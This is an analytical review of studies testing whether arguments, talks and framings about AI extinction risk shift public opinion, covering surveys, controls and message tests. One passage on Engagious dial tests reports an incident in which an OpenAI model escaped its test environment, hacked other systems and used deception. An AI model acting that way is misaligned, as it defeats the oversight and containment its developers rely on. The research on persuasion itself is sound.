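Shumer told The Information's video programme that he had been looking for words to explain AI to his parents. Brown doubted that the essay had reached the people it was for. His own mother wasn't on X, and he compared the essay to preaching at a church cookout. People who follow AI news are more likely to see, share and argue about such a post, so even a huge audience may include few lay sceptics.

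A view on X means only that the post appeared on a screen. The same person can count several times, and people who share a post to mock it add to the total. Suppose 50 million views came from 10 million people, a fifth of them read the essay, and 5% of those readers changed their minds. The essay would have persuaded 100,000 people. That would be remarkable for one essay, but even if all of them were American adults, they would be about 0.04% of that population, far too few for any ordinary poll to detect.

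Book sales are somewhat better evidence of attention, because buyers pay, but no better evidence of persuasion, since many people buy books they expect to agree with. Apart from a survey at one talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, there is little direct evidence of how any of the three works affected its audience's beliefs.

In national polls, YouGov's measure of concern about extinction rose over the period in which all three works appeared, while Pew's measure of general concern hardly moved. There was so much other AI news in the same months that neither result can prove whether any of the works changed public opinion.

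Advocates' arguments may matter most when they reach people with power. MIRI's strategy put policymakers first and the general public second, and it targeted the public partly because elected politicians want to please voters. Vice-President Vance said he had read *AI 2027*, and one reader in his position could affect policy more than a million people who scroll past an essay. But his statement doesn't show how the scenario affected his views. He might have finished it more worried, or more determined that America should win the race.

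## Can an argument change a sceptic's mind?

A few people have tested arguments about AI by asking audiences for their opinions before and after an essay, video or talk. In most of these tests, the average opinion moved a little towards the advocate's. But the tests mostly measured concern about AI or the perceived chance of extinction, and either can rise without any change in how soon or how fast people expect superintelligence to arrive.

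### Which steps people doubt

In September 2016 the blogger Scott Alexander was writing a persuasive essay about the dangers of AI and wanted to know whether a better one already existed. His Slate Star Codex post *AI Persuasion Experiment* invited readers to take part, especially those who thought the subject was stupid. They could stop reading whenever they liked, because Alexander thought a good persuasive essay should hold people's attention. More than 3,600 people answered the first questionnaire.

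In Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016), Alexander used the last digit of each reader's birth date to decide which of five essays they read. Four argued that AI is dangerous. The fifth, by the physicist Sean Carroll, discussed whether we live in a computer simulation and served as the control. Birth dates are unrelated to opinions about AI, so this worked nearly as well as assigning the essays at random. Alexander also removed the authors' names, and only about 10% of readers were fairly sure who had written their essay.

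Average concern about AI risk rose by 0.5 points on a scale from 1 to 10. People who read one of the AI essays ended up significantly more concerned than Carroll's readers, but the gap was small, since the averages of all five groups lay between 5 and 6. The four AI essays did not differ significantly from one another.

Alexander also asked how likely each step in the argument was, again from 1 to 10.

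| Step | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People invent human-level AI before 2100 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Human-level AI becomes superintelligent within 30 years | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Human-level AI becomes superintelligent within one year | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| A superintelligent AI turns hostile to humanity | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| A hostile superintelligence defeats humans | 6.8 | 7.1 |

Readers doubted most that superintelligence would follow human-level AI within a year, and second most that human-level AI would arrive this century. They were much more willing to accept that human-level AI would eventually lead to superintelligence. Of the four claims, they doubted "fast" and "soon" more than "possible" or "far-reaching". Alexander found this encouraging, because someone can worry about AI without accepting either of the doubted claims. It is less encouraging for advocates of the Singularity, whose case depends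 on both.

Someone can give "within one year" a low score without rejecting an intelligence explosion. One reader, alexmennen, did so because he thought a fast leap was likely but expected AI to need more than a year after reaching human level before it was capable enough to start one.

The essays seem to have helped a little with the step readers doubted most, since the score for "within one year" rose by 0.4 points. But Alexander published only before-and-after averages for the separate steps, without comparing them with the control group. Readers also answered on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely" rather than giving probabilities. As another reader, switchnode, complained, a 1 could stand for 14% or for 0.01%. A disbeliever whose estimate rose a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 1%, might tick 1 both times. This kind of scale will therefore miss many disbelievers who change their minds,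 though it can detect changes among doubters.

Some people's level of concern also didn't reflect their beliefs. Four participants gave the highest score to human-level AI arriving by 2100, to it turning hostile and to it defeating humanity, but rated their own concern at 1 or 2. One reader suggested that such people might trust someone else to solve the problem.

### One argument usually changes nothing

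Alexander's essays each made several arguments at length. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a 2024 survey that gave members of the American public one short argument each. The researchers first asked how likely it was that very advanced AI, if humanity developed it, would cause human extinction or leave people substantially disempowered. Each person then read one of eleven texts, rated from 1 to 5 how compelling it was, and answered the first question again.

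Afterwards, 65% of the 500 people gave the same probability as before, 20% (about 100) gave a higher one and 15% (about 75) a lower one. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points, from 24%. If people who changed their answer were equally likely to move up or down, a split at least as uneven as 100 to 75 would occur about one time in fourteen, so this is weak evidence that the arguments had any overall effect.

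The question was also conditional on very advanced AI existing. Somebody who thinks such AI is impossible can still raise their estimate of its danger from 10% to 20% after reading an argument. The survey therefore provides some evidence about belief in far-reaching effects, but none about whether people thought superintelligence was possible or near.

#### Counterarguments

In a first round with only 40 people, the researchers printed a few counterarguments under each argument. Twenty-one people became less worried and lowered their estimate, seven raised theirs and twelve did not change theirs. Chance would produce a split as uneven as 21 to 7 only about one time in eighty. In later rounds, the researchers removed the counterarguments, and estimates rose overall.

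AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, the list the survey was based on, suggests why. One argument is that humans dominate other animals because of their superior abilities, so an AI with abilities superior to ours would dominate us. One counterargument is that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but have not obviously dominated them. This counterargument is short and easy to picture, and the list doesn't reply to it.

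This result is awkward for an honest advocate, who should mention the best objections. A commenter proposed answering each objection after stating it, but the survey did not test this. A fall in the average does not show that the method failed, because people who hadn't known about a good objection should become less confident when they hear it.

#### A convincing argument about music

One of the eleven texts was a control. The researchers introduced it, like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it argued only that AI might contribute substantially to making music. People rated it the third most compelling of the eleven, though only two texts did less to raise their estimates of the danger.

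Participants may have judged only whether the text was true. AI does make music, so a person could find the case for that convincing without becoming more afraid. Some answers are harder to explain. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then lowered their estimate of the chance of disaster from 26% to 0%. The ranking is also uncertain, because only about 45 people read each text and the average ratings all fell between 2 and 3.

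The responses of Alexander's readers are also a reason to distrust opinions about an argument's quality. In the comments, some called Lyle Cantor's essay dull and academic, and others criticised the essay from the blog Wait But Why for its graph of "human progress" with no units. Yet both essays raised concern about as much as the others, at least at first. An advocate who asks a focus group which message is most convincing may learn very little about which one will change minds.

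#### The experts' low number

Advocates often argue that experts see a substantial chance, such as 5%, of human extinction from AI. This argument was the least effective of all at raising the public's estimates, which already had a median of 11% and an average of 24%.

A commenter on the AI Impacts post proposed that people had moved towards the experts' number. Most had guessed too high, so this meant lowering their estimates, which would be a sensible response. The same sentence should raise the estimate of somebody who starts at one in a million. Messages about expert consensus on climate change usually raise belief because most people guess too low.

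The most effective arguments were about what people could do with AI, for example that it could help somebody develop a catastrophic weapon, or give a few people the power to impose a future that everyone else would hate. Neither danger requires superintelligence, so a reader could be fully persuaded by both arguments and still reject the Singularity.

### Bigger shifts without a control group

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that campaigns to raise awareness of existential risks, tested the kind of articles and videos people see in the media. For a study posted in 2023, it ran ten surveys of 50 people each in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants answered the same questions before and after reading an article or watching a video about AI and extinction, such as a CNN clip of Stephen Hawking. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human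 extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos had a larger effect than articles.

This rise of 6.8 points is about five times the rise AI Impacts found. It also bears a little more broadly on the four claims, because a person who raises her estimate for this century must think dangerous AI could exist by then. But she doesn't have to expect superintelligence, since she may be thinking of terrorists with AI-designed viruses.

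The Observatory also asked people to list the three most likely causes of human extinction. After reading the article or watching the video, 40% of participants on average either added AI to their list or ranked it higher. This is weaker evidence of persuasion, because anyone who has just watched Hawking warn about AI will easily think of it a few minutes later.

In a follow-up in April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory showed seven more items to 350 Americans and asked them to rate their concern from 0 to 10. Concern rose least for a Fox News video (0.7 points) and most for items from CNN and *The Economist* (1.5 points). The Observatory suggested that trusted outlets persuade better, since participants trusted Fox News less. But the Fox video was about the White House's response to worries about AI, while the CNN item was an interview with Stuart Russell, so we can't tell from the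 survey whether the outlet or the content made the difference.

All these increases are larger than Alexander's half-point. The missing control group can't fully explain the difference, because his half-point was also a before-and-after figure. His readers already knew a lot about the subject, so an essay had less to add.

#### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the most dramatic headline figure. In March 2026 Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections such as that language models learn from human writing and may therefore understand human values unusually well. The audience asked questions at the end.

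About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed matching questionnaires before and after. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. The median rose from 50% to 70%.

Most participants, 54 of the 89, chose the same option both times, while 29 moved up and six moved down. The average rose by only about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose by 20 points because participants chose between seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares recorded each range by its midpoint. The median answer moved up by one range, and the midpoints there were 20 points apart.

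Before the event, 57% of the 89 people put the chance of disaster at 40% or more. Afterwards, 65% did, a net gain of about seven people.

Participants had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely without outside interference, so somebody who expected governments to ban superintelligence could still give a high number. A higher answer implies more belief in far-reaching effects, and probably in the possibility of very capable AI. Because the question set no date, it doesn't show whether participants expected such AI soon.

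Kestin's objections, which an advocate was present to answer, did not produce the fall that AI Impacts saw when it listed counterarguments. This fits the commenter's idea that an objection does less damage when a reply follows, but the two audiences were so different that it is only weak evidence.

### Other ways to get the same numbers

Opinions can appear to change in all these studies even if nobody has been persuaded. In the studies without a control group, the whole shift could in principle come from something other than persuasion.

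Politeness alone could explain the Harvard result. Neighbouring ranges on the questionnaire were mostly 17 to 20 points apart. If a third of the audience picked the next range up because they enjoyed the talk and knew what the speaker hoped for, the average would have risen by about six points, as it did. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this sort of pressure, though the anonymous poll may have reduced it. Soares also gave the talk and was one of the two people who analysed the results.

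Alexander's control group offers some protection against demand effects, but several of his readers realised which group they were in. One who had read Carroll's essay said he had just repeated his earlier answers without thinking about the later questions. Another, already sceptical, briefly wondered whether the essay was the best argument anyone could find. Both reactions would hold down the control group's answers and make the AI essays look more effective. A reader called suntzuanime also asked whether somebody "less beloved" than Alexander would get the same result.

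Another reader, PedroS, used Alexander's data to calculate what share of people each essay had persuaded. He got between 62% and 64% for the AI essays and 50% for the essay on simulations. If his count is right, about four-fifths of the people who seemed persuaded by an essay on AI would have seemed persuaded by one on something else. He did not say how he defined "persuaded", so the comparison is more useful than the exact numbers.

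Wilson reports a pilot study in which 52% of people became moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI after reading an article for three minutes. The study had no control group, so nobody can tell how much of that 52% the article caused.

The Observatory's scoring has a related weakness. It counted a person as more aware if their estimate rose, and as unaffected if it stayed the same or fell. By that rule, AI Impacts' arguments worked on 20% of people, and the 15% who moved the other way count as unaffected. Careless answers will produce some increases by accident, so a count of increases alone is always above zero. The Observatory's average is a better measure because it includes the decreases.

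The way people enter their answers also affects the results. AI Impacts let some participants type a number, some move a slider and some choose from buttons. Participants who used sliders changed their answers much more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice. Participants who used buttons gave lower estimates from the start. Two of the buttons were "under 1%" and "1–5%", which may have made a low answer seem more acceptable.

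Self-selection mainly makes a real change hard to generalise to other people, rather than creating a false one. The Harvard audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book about human extinction, and started with a median estimate of 50%. In a 2023 survey that Kestin and Soares cite, AI researchers gave a median of 5% to nearly the same question, and in Jain's poll of June 2026 only 27% of voters called extinction from AI likely. Most of Alexander's participants liked his blog. The Observatory recruited through Prolific, whose users, according to a commenter, are unusually liberal and well educated. It also paid participants to pay attention, whereas a sceptic who scrolls past a headline isn't paid to read it.

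Alexander's control group doesn't rule out the possibility that the arguments themselves hadn't mattered. A reader called Salem suggested this after noticing that four quite different essays had much the same effect. Spending half an hour on AI risk might be enough to make it seem more important. This is a plausible explanation for changes in concern, since being concerned about something is close to having it on your mind. It fits AI Impacts' first round less well, because those people also spent time thinking about AI risk and mostly became less worried.

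#### Better controls

Randomised experiments on the general public suggest that the effect is at least partly real. In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, Johanna describes one from an Oxford master's dissertation, in which 1,200 Americans either joined a control group or read one of three articles about the dangers of AI. The articles raised the perceived risk, and their tone affected by how much. Among readers of the most alarming article, 9% called the existential risk extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group, and the share who called it extremely low was a third of the control group's.

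The same pattern appeared when people estimated the likelihood of such a disaster within five or ten years, so the articles may have affected beliefs about how soon it could happen, as well as fear. Johanna warned that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses. The control group also got no article on AI risk, and so no hint from one about what the researcher hoped to find.

*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows how to deal with that, though it studied American attitudes to science funding and to protecting satellites from hackers, not AI risk. One group used an AI tool to write a story about how a crisis would affect their own lives. A second group read an expert's story on the same topic, so they could guess what the researchers hoped for as easily as the first group could. A third group used the same tool to write about an unrelated subject, such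 as meeting a celebrity.

The personal story's measured effect depended on the control. The story made satellite failures feel closer to people's own lives by 0.90 standard deviations compared with unrelated writing, but by only 0.38 compared with the expert's story. A study with only the first comparison would have credited the personal story with more than twice the effect. AI Impacts' music text was also a simple, useful control because it was labelled as an argument for danger. If people had only been trying to please the researchers, it should have raised their estimates as much as the real arguments did, but it was among the worst at raising them.

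### Newcomers and the well-informed

At Harvard, people who had heard little about the subject changed their views the most. The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing about it.

| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
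| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This pattern is what one would expect if the arguments changed people's minds, since people who already knew them learned nothing new. Politeness should have affected the experts too. But the groups are tiny, and the fall among experts comes from two people. Kestin and Soares also waited until after the event to ask about earlier exposure. Someone surprised by the talk might conclude that she had known little beforehand, which alone would produce part of the pattern.

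Alexander had looked for the same difference in a much larger group. Among the about 1,000 participants who had "a little familiarity" with AI risk, concern rose by 0.8 points, compared with 0.5 for everybody. He judged the difference too small to mean much. Only 2% of his readers had never heard of the debate.

Ashkinaze and colleagues provide firmer evidence, though on another subject, science funding. Compared with the expert's story, the personal story raised support by 0.32 standard deviations among people who knew little about the subject, but had almost no effect among those who knew more.

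In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. Each read one of four texts, including a summary of the dangers of AI by Stuart Russell, a vivid scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a news story as a baseline. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not by a statistically significant amount, and the four texts had about the same effect.

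That doesn't prove that experts can't be persuaded. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 per text. If Field had compared two groups' final answers, a difference of less than about 0.6 standard deviations could easily have been chance, and most effects in persuasion research are smaller than that. Some experts also had specific objections to what they read. More graphs would probably not have persuaded one of them, who complained of naive extrapolation from a graph and pointed out that if Moore's law continued for ever, transistors would eventually be smaller than physics allows.

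#### Does knowing more make people believe more?

Field found that the experts who worried least were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety research, and suggested that some scepticism comes from not having heard the arguments. One such idea is "instrumental convergence", which holds that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. The link was weak, though, and familiarity with this idea correlated at only −0.23 with thinking the risks overstated. Among Alexander's readers, knowing about AI risk correlated more strongly (0.47) with worrying about it.

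Alexander gave the more natural explanation, that people study a danger because they already think it matters. Field's sample included professional AI safety researchers, who know the vocabulary because they chose the job. His reading experiment directly tested whether reading the arguments changes experts' minds, and found no clear effect.

Knowing about AI in general is different from knowing the case for its dangers. In a Swedish survey, *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), people who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly tended to expect uncontrollable superintelligence slightly later. An advocate can't assume that better-informed people will be more likely to expect it soon.

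At Harvard there was no link between exposure and opinion before the talk, probably because the audience chose to attend. People who have barely heard of AI risk and think it silly don't go to a lecture about it, so the newcomers in the hall were people already interested by the title. They moved by 12 points from a high starting point. It is unknown how far the same talk would move a newcomer who starts at 1%, the kind of person most advocates would like to reach.

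### How long the effect lasts

Only Alexander, among these researchers, checked whether the effect lasted. After a month, about two-thirds of it remained, and every group that had read an AI essay was still significantly more concerned than the control group. Cantor's readers had lost more of their added concern than the others, which Alexander attributed to chance.

Alexander's control group matters more over a month than over an hour, because opinions have more time to change for reasons other than the argument. Otto's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* gives the Observatory's figures for how many Americans name AI, without prompting, among the three most likely causes of human extinction. The share rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, in the months after ChatGPT came out, and reached 24% in the latest survey. Otto calls the method rough. Still, without a control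 group, a researcher who presented an argument to a group in December 2022 and questioned it again in April might have credited the argument with a change that ChatGPT caused.

Dropout is a bigger problem for his estimate. The second questionnaire had 2,347 respondents, about a third fewer than the first. One reader wondered whether people who disliked the subject had skipped it. As Alexander replied, this could not have caused the original rise, which happened within a single sitting. But it could make the rise look more lasting than it was. By his rounded figures, concern rose by 0.5 points and then fell by 0.2, leaving 0.3. If everyone who failed to return had gone back to their old opinion, the lasting effect across all participants would be about 0.2 points.

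The Existential Risk Observatory did not measure how long the effects lasted, but cited earlier research suggesting that about half of such effects persist. In its plans for 2022, it had written that 15–20% of people who read an opinion article change their minds and that about half of those changes last. It cited these figures alongside the 1.2 million readers claimed by two Dutch newspapers that had printed its articles. But the percentage applies to people who read the article, and most newspaper readers skip most of the paper.

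## Which messages work better: extinction, jobs or a personal story?

A message about AI can begin with human extinction, the reader's job or a personal story. Researchers call this choice framing. Campaigners disagree about which frame works best, partly because they want different results.

A message can change what people believe, how much they worry or whether they take action, such as signing a petition or voting for a different candidate. One of these can change without the others. Scepticism about the Singularity is a matter of belief, but most tests of messages measure worry or willingness to act.

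### The Seismic test

The most direct comparison of themes comes from the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on the risks of AI. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages on 1,063 American adults, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the strongest and weakest in each set. The researchers wanted to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a politician.

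Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal. People more often picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the weakest, and existential risk came last. In a summary, Trippenbach and colleagues call it the lowest-performing theme in every demographic group, but in their detailed results it was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

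Making people choose between messages, rather than rate each one, stops them from calling everything important, but it only produces a ranking. Someone who would sign a petition after reading any of the 18 messages and someone who would never sign one could give identical answers to all 15 questions. The test can't show whether a message about jobs would make anyone act, or whether one about extinction would fail to. It also had no control group and did not measure beliefs before and after.

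Three sentences are also a small sample of what could be said about extinction, and a single sentence can greatly affect a theme's average. The mental health theme had a low average mainly because people disliked one message, about an AI therapist that made its user "doubt what's even real anymore". Without that message, people picked mental health messages as the strongest and the weakest about equally often.

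Trippenbach and colleagues openly want laws that reduce the risks of AI, including the risk of extinction, and they think politicians will pass them only under public pressure. So they had no obvious reason to want extinction messages to fail. But they had already argued that such messages would fail, partly because people avoid thinking about death, and they tested messages they had prepared themselves. Someone who expects a theme to do badly may unintentionally write weaker sentences for it.

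The jobs message may also have moved people more than the extinction message because they think AI is likely to eliminate jobs and unlikely to kill everyone. This is a simpler explanation than people avoiding thoughts of death. The test did not measure how likely people thought each danger was, so it can't distinguish people who avoid a frightening thought from people who don't believe it.

#### Worry without priority

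In June 2025, Seismic had also surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Yet 57% were concerned about its effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, around 60% of people in various polls were also concerned about losing control of AI.

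Concern about losing control was therefore about as common as concern about jobs, but messages about jobs and existential risk ranked at opposite ends four months later. The comparison is rough, because the polls covered different populations and people can lose control of an AI without going extinct. Still, it suggests that the number of people who worry about a danger poorly predicts what will move them to act.

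Google searches show a similar gap. Worldwide searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the Center for AI Safety published its statement in May 2023, but stayed very low. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when they rose along with searches about suicides linked to chatbots. Searching takes little effort, and a burst of interest may fade within days, so these figures are evidence of attention rather than lasting support.

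### Saying you will sign

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, gave people a chance to act, whereas the Seismic test only asked participants which message would make them act. In October and November 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some participants read no message, and the others read one of three statements by an invented politician. The pessimistic statement predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. The optimistic one predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and the balanced one combined the two.

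Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. The pessimistic statement raised this share by 6.7 percentage points and made people 12.1 points more likely to mention job losses when they explained their view. But it had no significant effect on their willingness to sign any of three petitions, and the optimistic and balanced statements each lowered that willingness by about three points.

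About 43% of the whole sample said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% of the sample signed when given a link at the end of the survey. People in the Seismic test probably also overstated what they would do. If they overstated it more for some themes than for others, the theme that does best in a survey may not get the most signatures.

The effect on policy views didn't last either. When 2,991 of the participants answered a second survey about two months later, Battiston and colleagues found no remaining difference between the groups. Their experiment shows that a message about jobs can briefly change opinions without producing action. They didn't test a message about extinction, so we can't tell from this experiment which theme works better.

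Seismic's own focus groups suggest one reason. Participants cared a great deal about jobs, but they rarely saw the risk to their own work as a political issue. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position.

Voting may be easier to influence than petition-signing. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) described a political candidate to each American respondent and randomly varied the candidate's party and position on AI. Both Trump and Harris voters were more likely to support candidates who wanted to make AI companies legally liable for harming children. This fits the strong result for children in the Seismic test. But respondents were again predicting their own behaviour, and none of the candidates campaigned on extinction. The Institute for Family Studies, which published the report, had publicly opposed attempts to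 stop American states from regulating AI.

The same survey suggests that the public will take a rogue AI seriously if the question describes a specific event. 70% of voters said an AI company should be held liable if its AI persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide, and 69% said so if its AI went rogue and shut down a power plant. Only 43% said so if its AI gave a student wrong answers. Since the first two figures are almost equal, extinction messages may do badly partly because they are vague. However, voters can support liability for an event they don't expect to happen.

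FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a guide to framing, also recommends using specific cases. It advises communicators to explain what decision an AI system is making, what data it uses and who suffers as a result. Its examples come from areas such as housing and health care, where communicators can point to a real person and decision. Advocates of the Singularity have no comparable example involving superintelligence.

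### Do extinction warnings crowd out other concerns?

Some critics object that warnings about extinction distract people from harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions and fake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions, about either catastrophe, immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in style.

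The catastrophe headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a scale from 1 to 5, their ratings were 0.28 points higher than the control group's in the first experiment and 0.25 points higher in the third. The third experiment also used a scale from 1 to 10, on which the difference was 0.31 points. That difference was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the large number of tests.

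If these headlines had distracted people, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen, but they mostly did not. In the first experiment, people who had read about catastrophe also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harms. In the second, the catastrophe headlines lowered ratings of how serious immediate harms would be by 0.42 points out of 10, which narrowly missed statistical significance after the correction. This drop did not recur in the larger third experiment. The paper's title is therefore a little too firm, but there was no consistent sign of distraction across the experiments.

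Hoes and Gilardi's findings are compatible with the Seismic result because the two studies measured different things. Hoes and Gilardi's participants judged what AI could do, how likely it was and how much it would matter. Someone may think AI is more dangerous after reading five headlines and still choose the jobs message as the one that would make her write to a politician. In their third experiment, all groups rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. This supports the simpler explanation of the Seismic ranking, that people are most willing to act on the dangers they think most likely.

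Warnings could also distract institutions even if they don't distract individuals. A reader can worry about extinction and biased software at the same time, but a parliamentary committee can hold only so many hearings and a foundation has a limited budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like descriptions of AI, points out that Hoes and Gilardi's result does not rule this out.

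### Did the autumn of 2026 change the answer?

In September 2026, 73% of Americans told Quinnipiac they were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. This is compatible with Seismic's claim that extinction is a weak theme, because Seismic made people choose between messages, while Quinnipiac's respondents could say they were very concerned without having to choose. In Jain's poll that June, far more voters thought extinction from AI was likely than ranked AI among their most important issues.

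Still, the Seismic test was run almost a year before the incidents and warnings of 2026, and the public's priorities began to change in between. In January 2026, Blue Rose Research (2026) found that Americans ranked AI only 29th of 39 issues, but that its importance had risen more than any other issue's over the previous year. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the June poll with Jain, worried that only a crisis would make AI a leading issue.

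Dial tests by the research firm Engagious that summer suggest that a real incident can make a warning more believable. In these tests, people turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each part of a message. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women.

In July, Engagious told participants to worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment, hacked other systems and used deception. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, they no longer dismissed future dangers as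 implausible scaremongering.

This is one of the few message tests that address belief as well as worry. It also offers a different explanation of why extinction messages fail. The July audience had no reason to think a catastrophe could happen, and a real incident supplied one. But Engagious gives no numbers for this effect, and it had changed other parts of the message between rounds. For example, it replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising, and acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction. Without a control group, nobody can tell how much each change contributed.

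The order of topics may matter too. Engagious recommends starting with present problems, such as jobs and harm to children, then describing the incident, and finally raising catastrophe. The Seismic test could not examine this sequence because it compared themes as separate short messages. A longer explanation may also work better than a sentence. After the Harvard event, 96% of the audience members who completed both questionnaires told Kestin and Soares that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but nearly as many had thought so beforehand.

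The new circumstances could have made extinction a stronger theme without making it stronger than jobs, since forecasts of job losses also became more common in 2026. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the forced choice with the same 18 messages rather than run another poll about concern.

### Good news, bad news and human-like words

Bad news about AI seems to affect opinion more than good news does. In May 2024, researchers randomly assigned about 3,000 Americans to read an invented news article about AI's benefits, an equally long one about its risks, or neither. Both articles covered jobs, health care, public safety and education. Participants then rated AI's future effects in areas like these on a scale from 1 to 7. The article on benefits raised the average rating by 0.40 points, while the one on risks lowered it by 0.80. Only the article on risks affected support for regulation,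 which it increased slightly. Because each article covered several subjects at once, the experiment can't show whether jobs or health care had more influence.

Meikle, by contrast, found that people were less inclined to believe a forecast about AI if it predicted a bad outcome. Both results can be right, because Meikle measured whether people believed a prediction and this experiment measured whether they expected AI to do good or harm. An alarming article can make readers dislike AI more even if they doubt some of its predictions.

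Grand promises do badly as well. Engagious also tested an optimistic message, much like Kurzweil's, that promised exponential improvements in health, longevity, food production and the economy, but participants did not believe many of its claims. Toscano and Stone showed voters real quotations without naming the speakers, and found that smaller promises did better. Altman's statement that AI would speed up scientific progress drew 38% agreement and 18% disagreement. Marc Andreessen's statement that AI was perhaps the best thing civilisation had ever created, and its development a moral obligation, drew 32% agreement and 31% disagreement.

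Another common worry is that human-like words such as "thinks" and "decides" encourage readers to imagine a mind, which misleads them about what AI can do and feeds hype. If critics are right about this, an advocate could make superintelligence more believable just by using such verbs.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested this on 815 Americans. Most read seven or eight pages of neutral explanation about either chatbots or the systems that recommend films and products. Each text had two versions. One version of the chatbot text said that nobody fully understood how chatbots "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants answered questions such as who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people might lose control of it and whether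 it will replace doctors.

The human-like wording made little or no difference. When Hou and colleagues combined the results for both technologies, the evidence favoured no meaningful effect on 12 of 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. A single reading session can't rule out an effect from seeing such language every day for years.

A further 97 participants read real articles about catastrophic risks, one of which compared AI with nuclear weapons. Hou and colleagues reported the results as Bayes factors, which measure how many times more likely the data are if opinion changed than if it did not. The Bayes factor was about 147,000 for whether AI is good or bad for society, so opinion almost certainly shifted towards "bad" after people read the articles. People also became less confident that testing could make AI safe, with a Bayes factor of about 37. But the questions about testing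 were different before and after the reading, which may explain some of that change.

The results for beliefs about AI's future were much weaker. It was unclear whether people became more convinced that humans could lose control of AI. The data were about seven times more likely if people had not changed their minds about whether AI would match and replace human workers than if they had. The articles made people gloomier about AI but did not make them think it would become more capable, so an advocate who measured only gloom would have mistaken them for a success.

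### A story about your own life

A personal story might help in a different way, by making a remote event feel relevant. The As-If Machine, which Ashkinaze and colleagues presented in October 2026, is a website where people and an AI write such stories together. A participant first answers questions about her circumstances. The AI uses her answers to write how the event begins for her, predict how it would affect her and plan a plot. She then continues the story, and whenever she pauses, the AI suggests the next few words, which she can accept or ignore. In the first experiment, people wrote for about six minutes.

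That experiment, with 1,007 Americans, was about science funding. The story began with the participant learning that she faced a 14-month wait to see a medical specialist because the government had cut grants for training specialists. The second experiment, with 894 people, was about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted everyday life. The table shows how much higher, in standard deviations, people who wrote a personal story scored than those who read an expert's story or used the machine to write about something unrelated.

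| Outcome | Compared with | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|---|
| How close the risk felt | Expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| How close the risk felt | Unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Support for the policy | Expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Support for the policy | Unrelated writing | 0.10 | 0.67 |

The effect on closeness was almost the same for both subjects, but the effect on policy views was larger for a satellite attack than for science funding. Compared with the expert's story, writing about a satellite attack would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 71st percentile of support. Writing about science funding would move them to the 56th percentile, and the difference from unrelated writing was small enough to be due to chance.

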